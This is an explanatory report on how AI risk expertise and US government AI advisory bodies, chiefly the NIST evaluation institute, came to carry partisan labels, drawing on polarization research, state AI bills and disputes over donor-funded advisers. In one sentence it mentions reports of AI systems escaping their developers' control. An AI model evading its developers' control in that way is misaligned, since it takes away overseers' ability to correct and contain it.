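# Partisan labels on AI risk expertise and their effects on government AI advisory bodies

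## The bodies that advise on AI risk, and what a party label means

AI risk expertise is technical knowledge of the harms that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause, from cyberattacks and new weapons to a loss of human control over AI systems. Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies to gather this knowledge, and some American politicians and commentators have come to treat warnings about AI, and the experts who give them, as belonging to one political side. Partisan coding is the process by which an audience comes to see a view, an expert or an institution this way, and a party label is the result. Politicization is political control over who advises, what they study or what they may publish. Partisan coding and politicization can each occur without the other.

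### Who appoints, who dismisses, who publishes

An evaluation institute is a government body whose staff test AI models. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency whose scientists and engineers develop measurements and technical standards. The department called it the AI Safety Institute (AISI) from 2023 and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump signed an order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "artificial intelligence". The institute's tests include automated evaluations of a model's general capabilities, for instance in software, according to slides from NIST (2026).

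The Commerce Secretary picks the institute's leaders. In April 2024, Gina Raimondo, secretary under President Biden, named five senior staff, including the researcher Paul Christiano as head of AI safety, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. No statute gives the director a fixed term, and one director lost the job within days of his hiring in April 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). No statute requires NIST or the department to release the test findings, and the findings are not binding. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes an office with the right expertise but little money, authority or influence. The center played only a peripheral part when the administration put export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, and when it delayed and then approved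 OpenAI's GPT 5.6.

An advisory committee is a panel, mostly of outsiders such as professors and executives, that an official or agency appoints for advice. It has no laboratory and usually no power to decide anything. NIST has a long-standing one, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. Federal law requires it to have at least nine members and to review NIST's programs, according to the legal reference site PolicyRisk.

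The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) governs most such panels. The agency must file a charter, which normally expires after two years unless renewed. It must announce meetings in advance, hold them in public unless a recognized ground for secrecy applies, keep minutes, and let anyone inspect the committee's papers, subject to the usual exemptions for government records. A committee's report therefore usually reaches the public even when the agency dislikes it. Membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and the agency must guard against inappropriate influence on the advice by special interests or the official who appointed the members.

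The Act still leaves officials considerable discretion. It contains no formula for balance and no mention of party membership. Opponents of one climate panel have gone to court over the rules on balance and openness. The appointing official can normally remove members at any time, so an incoming secretary can dismiss a whole panel. A federal officer must approve each meeting and its agenda, and a government that wants less advice can call no meetings.

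FACA applies to some presidential councils but exempts committees made up wholly of federal officers and employees. An exempt committee can meet in private and needs no balance of viewpoints, and the president decides what it publishes. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) includes outsiders, so the Act applies to it. The president appoints its members and can dismiss them. ABC News reported that Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from PCAST. His Super Intelligence Force, by contrast, is a group of officials. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) names the Director of National Intelligence as its leader and lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members.

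### The legal basis of the US institute

The Biden administration, not Congress, created the US institute. NIST traces it to President Biden's direction and to the duties that his executive order on AI gave the Commerce Department. In June 2026, FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that the institute still "lacks a formal authorization from Congress". NIST itself gets its basic functions from provisions of the US Code, which are listed by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The president also needs the Senate's consent to appoint NIST's head. For NIST's AI work, its *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* cites both acts of Congress and presidential orders.

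The institute gets its authority from this parent agency, which is presumably why it survived when Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A Commerce Secretary can therefore also rename the institute, change its tasks or close it without a new law. Congress provides money, up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), or about an eighth of what the British counterpart receives. But a yearly appropriation does not determine who leads the staff or when they publish.

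The institute also depends on the companies, because it has no power to demand a model for testing. Biden's administration relied on voluntary promises from leading developers, and the Trump administration kept that arrangement when it renamed the body in 2025. According to a summary by SSTI, a non-profit concerned with innovation policy, the Commerce Department's announcement made voluntary agreements with developers one of the center's tasks. A company can decline, or hand over a model on its own terms, and an institute that embarrasses a company may find access harder to get next time. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates this dependence when it says that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. The center runs tests of its own, though no developer has to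 submit to them.

Several bills would establish the institute in law, but none had passed by October 2026. One cleared committee in September 2024 and went no further, although the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among its supporters. In February 2026, Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, reintroduced a Senate bill that Office of Sen. Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026) describes as a way to promote voluntary standards. In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, a bill by Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then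 withdrew it. The committee also accepted a Democrat's amendment that would have the center assess trends in autonomous AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers.

Enacting H.R. 9363 would change less than one might expect. Testing would be voluntary for companies, and the center could not regulate them, according to Modern Action, a site that explains bills to constituents. The substitute text from the House Science Committee (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary study whether to move the center within the department or turn it into an agency. A broader draft by Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would authorize $100 million a year for three years, but the Commerce Secretary would still appoint the director, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). The draft's chances of passing also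 depend on the suspension of state AI laws, which is much more contentious than the center.

Statutes of this kind would secure the institute's existence but little of its independence. For comparison, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes a clause in the annual defense bill that would require the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior military leaders on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Congress can thus require a department to have a body and still leave the department's leaders in charge of it.

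Cantwell's more recent proposal would move away from voluntary testing. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a plan under which NIST would set safety standards, government and third-party testers would continuously examine the most advanced models, and developers would have to report safety incidents. The plan has no legislative text yet, and Cantwell's side has left the penalties to be negotiated later.

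### The main positions on AI risk

People worry about different AI risks. Some researchers stress catastrophic risk, the possibility that very capable systems escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon, killing vast numbers of people. Critics of that emphasis point to present harms, such as biased decisions about jobs and loans, and think talk of future catastrophe distracts from them. Security officials tend to focus on hackers, weapons and foreign rivals. Others, many of them in industry, think the greater danger is that rules will slow innovation, causing the country to forgo medical and economic gains or fall behind China. In practice, these positions overlap a good deal. Cantwell's framework, for example, covers loss of control, AI-powered cyberattacks, children's use of AI and automated "consequential decisions".

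Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, comes into the debate mainly through catastrophic risk. It grew up around 2010 among philosophers at Oxford and donors in the United States. Its adherents give to causes such as malaria prevention and animal welfare. Some members and donors treat AI catastrophe as a priority and have funded a fair amount of the research on it. Many specialists in the subject have no connection with EA, and EA is not a political party or part of one. It is reasonable to ask whether EA money gives a government adviser a conflict of interest, but that is a question about funding, as it is with industry money.

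None of these positions logically belongs to a party. Whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen is a question of fact. Choosing a remedy involves values, but even then people's reasons don't divide neatly by party. A conservative may fear reckless social change or the power of large technology firms, and a progressive may want AI companies to face the same rules as drug makers. Republicans who object to a left-wing slant in chatbots are complaining about bias, even if Democrats use the word for something else. When Raimondo expanded the institute in 2024, she spoke of safeguarding "our global leadership" and harnessing AI's benefits, which a Republican secretary could also have said.

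Some Republicans in Congress have recently joined Democrats in work on AI safety. Seven of the 26 founding members of a new House AI safety caucus are Republicans, and one of its three chairs is Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). In October 2026, Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, joined the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell in asking the White House to give CAISSI an adequate budget, technical expertise and the capacity for independent tests (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has said he would like a role for "independent judges" in AI safety.

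The sharper dispute is over whether to compel companies. Cantwell wants mandatory tests, whereas Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Yet the administration sought its voluntary pact after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, and Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", which suggests he thinks the danger is real.

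### Opinion gaps, labels and control

Arguments about whether AI risk has become "political" often mix up four things. One is a gap in opinion between the parties. The House caucus is a small example among lawmakers. Seven of its 26 members are Republicans, a respectable number given the White House's position but well short of half. Evidence about voters would have to come from surveys that ask representative samples of both parties the same question, preferably over several years. We could not infer attitudes to experts from a gap in opinion by itself, because Republicans might think catastrophe less likely than Democrats do and still trust the people who study it.

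A label on the messenger means that an audience assigns an expert to a side and weighs the expert's findings accordingly. For example, a listener might discount what Christiano says about biological weapons because a Democratic secretary appointed him, although the appointment does not reveal how he votes and has no bearing on the biology. Researchers could detect such a label by giving people identical findings under different names and checking whether belief changes with the name. Hostile remarks by politicians are weaker evidence, because they show only that somebody tried to attach a label, which the audience may have ignored.

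People can also attach the label to an institution, regardless of who works there. The US institute was open to this from the start, since Raimondo's announcement credited its recruitment of talent to "President Biden's leadership". Signs of an institutional label would include party-line votes on the budget, or trust that rises among one party's voters and falls among the other's when the White House changes hands but the work stays the same. The votes so far are evidence against such a label, since the House committee was unanimous. Michael Kratsios, Trump's top science official, told Obernolte at a hearing that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported. The removal of "safety" from the institute's name in 2025 is more ambiguous, because an administration may dislike a topic without regarding the staff as opponents.

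Political control concerns what officials do to the work, regardless of how the public views the people who do it. In November 2026, two former officials said anonymously that CAISSI's leadership had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that findings might be altered or muted, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the center prominence and money. The story describes a way officials could exert control but reports no instance of a changed finding. The critics also feared deference to the technology industry rather than to a political party. An order to drop a topic, or a draft that officials altered before publication, would be stronger evidence of political control. The best evidence would be a comparison of how officials treated convenient and inconvenient results.

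Dismissals and withheld reports can have causes other than a party label. New administrations routinely replace their predecessors' appointees. Ethics lawyers may object to an adviser's shares in an AI company, and a quarrel between the White House and one developer can affect people who used to work for that developer. A security agency may withhold a test result because it describes how to carry out an attack. These causes leave evidence, such as financial disclosures or classification decisions, and anyone who attributes a dismissal or a withheld report to a party label needs to look for it first.

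## How a technical question acquires a party label

Most technical questions never divide voters by party. On those that do, usually neither party has a position at first and few voters have an opinion. Then prominent figures from one party take up the subject, or somebody ties it to an issue on which the parties already disagree. Supporters learn which answer goes with their party and move toward it. Eventually the division can sustain itself, because anyone who adopts the other party's answer looks disloyal. The order of these steps varies, and the process can stop at any point.

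### From an open question to a fixed division

Nanotechnology never acquired much of a party label. *Contested science*, a study of how people update their beliefs, found that 8.8% of participants became more extreme in their existing view of nanotechnology after seeing evidence about it, compared with 11.9% for climate change. The difference is modest, and the study classified individuals rather than parties, but earlier research also found climate change more polarized.

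An elite cue is a signal from a politician or other prominent figure that shows followers which side of an issue is theirs. People rely on such cues most when they can't easily judge a subject for themselves. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) puts climate change in this category because public understanding lags far behind the science. A cue can also come from the other side. A Republican who hears a disliked Democrat call for action on a problem may conclude that Republicans should oppose that action.

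Issue ownership can let legislators take a partisan position on AI without a new cue from their leaders. A party owns an issue when voters already associate it with that party and know roughly what the party thinks, as with racial justice and the Democrats. If someone presents AI as a threat to racial justice, legislators can base their position on AI on their party's existing position on racial justice.

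Some supporters then bring their opinions into line with their party and others change party, so the gap between the parties can grow while the average level of concern stays the same. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* uses a mathematical model of a population that starts out evenly split on a question, with no difference between the parties. In the model, if people like their own party and dislike the other, the parties move to opposite sides after only a few members of one party change their minds. Real voters have other reasons for their opinions, so it would probably take more than that to divide the parties.

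Which party ends up on which side of an issue may be partly luck. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments with 4,581 people in parallel "worlds". In some worlds, participants could see earlier answers from each party, and in others they answered alone. The gaps between the parties were much larger where people could see others' answers. A position that Democrats favored in one world could be the Republican position in another, depending on who had answered first.

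*The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which a less appealing option can keep an early lead. Suppose people choose one after another between options A and B, and A is less appealing. Let *d* be the gap between the probabilities of choosing B and A when the two are equally popular. Let *M* be the jump in A's probability when its share of earlier choices goes from just under half to just over half. If *M* is larger than *d*, the group can settle on A permanently. For example, if 45% would choose A when the options are equally popular, *d* is 0.10. If taking a narrow lead raises A's probability from 35% to 55%, *M* is 0.20, and A can keep its lead because it attracts more than half of the newcomers.

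Gelastopoulos and colleagues reanalyzed three experiments, including the one on political parties, and found that groups generally corrected themselves when the boost an option got from becoming the majority choice was smaller than the effect of the quality difference between the options. A party label is therefore presumably more likely to stick on questions where laypeople see little difference between the answers, as they often will when the evidence is technical.

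### Identity-protective cognition and its replications

Identity-protective cognition is the tendency to judge evidence by whether accepting it would set a person against their own group. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, developed the idea in studies of what he calls cultural cognition. He sees the motive as fairly sensible, because one voter's opinion about the climate makes no difference to the climate, but a voter who holds an opinion their group rejects could lose friends.

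Kahan's best-known experiment used a table of results from a fictional study. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, and rose in 107 cities without it and fell in 21. Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of the others, so the figures support gun control. A hasty reader who compares only 223 with 107 decides that gun control increases crime.

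Kahan's team gave participants a table about either gun control or a skin cream, and varied at random which answer was correct. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream table. They also did better on the gun control table when the correct answer suited their politics, but not when it didn't. The political gap was therefore widest among the most numerate. Kahan has also found that better reasoners are further apart on the risks of climate change and nuclear power, according to *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*.

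Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the numeracy result. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) cites one independent replication, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. Kahan and a co-author had suggested that small, unrepresentative samples might explain the failures, so Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand tested 2,355 Americans from a nationally representative panel, about twice as many as in the original study, on gun control and four other contentious topics. Numerate people did better by the same amount whether or not the right answer suited their politics.

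Yet Stagnaro and colleagues also found that participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their side, and most of that difference remained after the team allowed for prior beliefs. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* likewise found political bias, but its test of whether numeracy made the bias worse was inconclusive. So there is decent evidence that people misread facts in their side's favor, but much weaker evidence that clever people do it more.

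The theories make different predictions about a new issue. If elite cues are the main cause, opinion should shift after politicians speak, and shift back if they reverse themselves, with the largest changes among people who follow the news. If identity-protective cognition matters most, a gap should persist after the politicians fall silent, because by then the belief marks group membership. If issue ownership matters most, the parties should divide over some uses of a technology but not others, and an observer could guess which party would take which side before anybody had given a cue. The experiments by Macy and colleagues favor cues over ownership, since the party that took each side varied between the separate experimental groups, but a real dispute about AI usually has a history.

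### State legislators and early AI bills

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, looked for early signs of this process in American AI policy. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2%. They also followed AI regulation through hearings and votes in four case studies from Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022. Their framework lists four things that could trigger a party division: the definition of the problem, the policy tool, the stakeholders who take part, and the policy area people attach the issue to.

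In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, 65% of legislators thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Almost all (96%) wanted AI to be carefully managed. The parties were further apart on policy tools. Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building up government capacity and expertise in AI, which is roughly what an evaluation institute is for. The table gives some of the survey's other results.

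| Legislators' view | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support data privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation of AI | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating jobs | 30% | 18% |
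| Risks outweigh benefits in personalized recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

The pattern fits issue ownership fairly well. Among uses of AI, Democrats and Republicans differ most over policing and weapons, on which the parties had well-known positions long before AI, and hardly at all over self-driving cars. But the sample had only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a real gap of ten points could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The apparent agreement on some questions is therefore less certain than the large disagreements. The sample also overrepresented Republicans (65%, compared with 54% of all state legislators) and included nobody from California or Texas, and legislators who answer an email about AI may be unusually interested in it.

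The outcome in Idaho depended on how the bill's supporters defined the problem. In 2019 Representative Chaney, a Republican, sponsored a bill on algorithms that courts use to assess defendants before trial. The original text required proof that these tools were "free of bias". Another representative denied that the bias existed, and a witness for the state's criminal defense attorneys called it "a theoretical potential problem" compared with the real unfairness of bail. Chaney and his allies then argued that people should at least be able to see how the tools worked. The bill narrowly passed committee. Legislators then removed the bias requirement but kept public access to information about the tools, and the amended bill passed unanimously.

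Jacobson and colleagues explain the change by pointing out that racial bias was already a party issue and algorithmic transparency was not. It probably also helped that the amendment spared the state a test of bias that nobody was sure how to carry out, and that an established industry wanted the bill. The head of the American Bail Coalition, whose member companies lose business when courts release defendants without bail, was central to drafting and amending it. Some Republicans may have voted for the bill to protect that industry.

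A 2019 Illinois bill required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews, and it passed with support from both parties. In 2021 an amendment required employers that relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. A small group of Republicans voted against it, although it had no enforcement provisions. Another Republican, Representative Wheeler, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water". The amendment changed the policy tool from notice and consent to reporting, but it also changed the problem being addressed by bringing in race, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated in this case.

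The early consensus in Illinois may also have been weaker than the vote suggested. Some Republicans may support a notice requirement because it implicitly approves the technology and heads off stricter rules, while some Democrats may see it as a first step toward those rules. Jacobson and colleagues call this "pseudo-consensus", and it is a reason to be cautious about treating bipartisan votes on voluntary AI testing as evidence of agreement.

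Two Colorado bills drew different stakeholders and different voting patterns. In 2021, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing or wanted radical changes to it. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill paused police and public school purchases of facial recognition systems and set up a group to develop policy. Six academics testified, all in favor, and some Republicans voted for the bill, including vocal opponents of the insurance bill.

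The two bills differed in too many other ways to credit the academics with the lack of conflict. The insurance bill regulated private companies with experienced lobbyists. The facial recognition bill restrained government agencies, and only two witnesses testified against it, one from a trade association and one from Clearview AI, a young company with little lobbying history. The association of police chiefs encouraged a pause. Racial discrimination dominated the insurance debate but was one concern among several in the facial recognition debate. Academics may also be more willing to testify on a bill that the parties aren't already fighting over, so the lack of conflict could explain their presence.

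The facial recognition bill covered schools as well as policing, which may have kept it out of the usual argument about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", in which advocates attach an issue to the policy area where the politics are most favorable. They studied only bills that became law, which excludes bills that died because of party conflict.

The survey gives the academics some indirect support. Republican legislators ranked academics lower than Democrats did as people to listen to on AI generally, but the parties ranked them about equally on ethics and on security and competitiveness. Republicans also ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. These answers suggest an expert might keep both parties' attention by sticking to a specific question, but legislators' rankings of whom to consult are weak evidence of whom they would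 believe.

### Did party cues come first on climate change?

Opinion about climate change has a much longer record. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Unbalanced*, Republicans and Democrats differed little in their beliefs about it before the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, a treaty on cutting greenhouse gas emissions. In Gallup polls, the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who said they worried a great deal about climate change grew from 14 percentage points in 2000 to 49 in 2017. A shift in either party can widen the gap, so we can't tell from these figures alone how far Republicans had turned against the science.

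*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) tested whether party cues came before climate skepticism. It combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of skepticism, quarterly for 2001 to 2014 and annual for 1986 to 2014, and used automated analysis to track party messages in the news. Messages from Democratic politicians tended to come before increases in Republican skepticism. In an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited online, Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science also reported more skeptical views.

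In their Breakthrough Institute essay, which explains their research to general readers, Merkley and Stecula give some reasons why Democratic messages might have mattered more than Republican ones. Since the 1990s, at least 90% of Democratic messages had supported climate science or action, while under 20% of Republican messages during George W. Bush's presidency cast doubt on the science. Democrats were also much more visible. In 2007, Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, featured in more than half of Fox News stories about climate change. About 75% of Republicans had an unfavorable view of him when his documentary came out in 2006.

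This is fairly good evidence that cues helped to widen the gap after 2001, but weaker evidence of how the gap opened. The quarterly series starts several years after Kyoto, and the annual one covers only 29 years, too few to separate causes that were changing together. The order of events doesn't rule out a common cause either. Democrats talk more about the climate when they are promoting laws to cut emissions, and Republicans may have been reacting to the laws.

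Other studies give more weight to Republicans' own leaders. *Political Parties and Climate Change Skepticism* (Meyer, 2018) compared places where a Republican had narrowly won the governorship with places where one had narrowly lost, since such places should otherwise be similar. A Republican win lowered the probability that a Republican constituent believed in global warming by about 11 to 16 percentage points and had no such effect on Democrats. This is stronger causal evidence than the time series, although a governor can influence opinion through policy as well as speech.

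In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Elite cues seem to matter most on issues where people aren't already guided by an older loyalty, such as a religious one.

The fossil fuel industry and conservative think tanks are unlikely to have persuaded most skeptical voters directly, although a popular alternative explanation blames them for misleading the public. Merkley and Stecula studied news articles from 1984 to 2014 and found that climate deniers appeared in no more than a quarter of them. The campaign could still have swayed Republican politicians, who then influenced their voters, and Merkley and Stecula concede that it may have affected officeholders.

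### Disliking the remedy

People might also deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. Campbell and Kay (2014) tested this in four studies in *Solution Aversion*. When they paired scientists' estimate of future warming with taxes or government regulation, 22% of Republicans accepted the estimate, according to IFLScience, compared with 55% when they paired it with new technology from the free market. Another of their studies found similar skepticism about crime among people who favored gun control, so the tendency isn't limited to conservatives.

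If solution aversion explains the climate gap, a Republican who proposed the same regulations would change few minds, whereas a Democrat who proposed a market remedy might do well. If party cues explain it, the Republican should do well and the Democrat should change few minds. The two explanations are hard to separate outside a laboratory, because Democrats proposed most of the regulation and a Republican may hear the word "regulation" as a Democratic signal. *'The Green New Deal' as partisan cue* (McConnell, 2022) tried to separate the name of a Democratic climate program from its contents in an experiment with 1,203 residents of the rural western United States, and found strong evidence that the name worked as a party cue. Dislike of the remedy is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the difference between 22% and 55% is too large to ignore.

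Early evidence on AI shows a dislike of regulation without much denial of the problem. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Republicans and Democrats held similar views on most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were consistently more supportive of regulation. Between the two surveys, as ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention, agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, narrowing the gap from 32 points to 16.

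Attention can therefore grow without increasing division, at least while neither party has made the issue its own. Solution aversion may also arise only when a proposed remedy is definite and costly, and in 2023 Congress had not passed any comprehensive regulation of AI.

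## How AI risk acquired political labels in the United States

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It asked developers to evaluate their models for safety and to report on those with potential military applications, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. It also told agencies to guard against discrimination by algorithms. At the time, both parties had settled positions on civil rights but not on catastrophic risk, and the order addressed both issues. Republicans could therefore object to it for reasons unrelated to weapons or loss of control, much as Idaho legislators had objected to the bias test in a bill about court algorithms.

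### Staff paid by donors

About two weeks before the order, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, for which Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022, placed the fellows. The Republican senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young each had a fellow, as did the Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Richard Blumenthal.

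The critics whom Politico quoted were academics and ethics specialists rather than Republican politicians. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy, and that a licensing regime would entrench the largest companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

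Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or pursue particular policies. However, in a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while also saying that the program valued ideological diversity.

Other outlets gave the story a political slant. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, retold it with a "left-wing" organization at its center. The left-wing online show TYT (2023) presented the same reporting as a case of billionaires shaping AI policy from inside Congress. Because the facts were identical, the political side that an audience assigned to the network depended on which outlet retold them.

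### Republicans take up the complaint

Republicans were uneasy about donor-paid staff before the argument over catastrophic risk began. Iowa senator Grassley (2023) wrote to the White House science office about possible conflicts of interest involving staff whose salaries came from a non-profit with ties to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. His complaint did not involve effective altruism. In 2024 Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies about AI fellows and named Moskovitz. He argued that large AI companies were influencing Biden's policy "from the inside" to hold back competitors.

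Republicans adopted these complaints as a party position in their July 2024 platform. They promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas" on AI. This was the first signal to voters from a whole party. The platform applied the left-wing label to the order as a whole and did not mention catastrophic risk.

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. According to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), he soon directed officials to end the measures that followed from it. In February 2025 Vance told an international summit in Paris that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". That was a more direct cue than the platform, because Vance disparaged the subject itself and his audience included foreign governments with their own safety institutes.

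### The case against the "doomers"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's chief AI adviser during 2025, developed the fullest version of the accusation. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, and Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, have made similar arguments.

Their argument can hold even if everyone involved is honest. A few donors who fear AI catastrophe pay for research at several institutions and for staff in government. A senator who then hears warnings from an aide, a think tank and a witness may take them for independent opinions. Something like this happened in September 2023, when a Senate subcommittee heard about long-term risks from a scientist at RAND, a large policy research organization, and from the head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy had given RAND more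 than $15 million that year and had provided almost all of CSET's funding.

The argument also holds that people who call for AI regulation stand to gain from it. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and former Biden officials later took jobs there. A company worth billions can afford licenses and compulsory tests more easily than a start-up can. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen compared the politics of AI to Prohibition, when Baptists campaigned against alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers profited from the ban. On this view, even sincere warnings about AI help established companies. Andreessen also tied the argument to the Democrats, saying in late 2024 that Biden officials had told him not to back AI start-ups because the government would allow only a few large companies to operate.

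Sacks made his best-known attack on October 14, 2025, in reply to a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. He wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry has shaped the rules meant to restrain it so that they work to its advantage. Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy".

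A few weeks later, Sacks widened his attack to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology culture who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk and traced over $1 billion to a small circle of donors. Sacks claimed that this money had bought the American public's distrust of AI, citing a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

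### What the Matheny documents contain

Jason Matheny founded CSET, held senior White House posts on technology and security from March 2021 to June 2022, and now runs RAND. Records released under the Freedom of Information Act cover his use of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and non-profits. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) refers to "staff" but names only one person, Benjamin Buchanan, who came from CSET and helped write the administration's AI policies.

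The financial details are less damaging than the headline implies. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so Open Philanthropy was not paying for his work at the White House. However, the foundation had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic at about the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government. Buchanan also played a central part in restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic urged Trump to keep in 2025.

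The claim that the connections caused the policy is an inference. Anthropic released no public product until 2023, and many politicians with no stake in the company wanted to stop China from getting advanced chips. The Washington Examiner itself cautions that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also said that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. In September 2023, more than a year after leaving the White House, Matheny joined a trust that helps govern Anthropic. RAND describes him as a trustee with no financial interest.

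### Replies to Sacks

The weakest part of Sacks's case is the claim that donors manufactured public distrust. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the dangers the donors emphasize. If donors had created the distrust, people's fears should match the donors' message more closely. Polls in two countries can also differ for many reasons, including censorship and faster economic growth.

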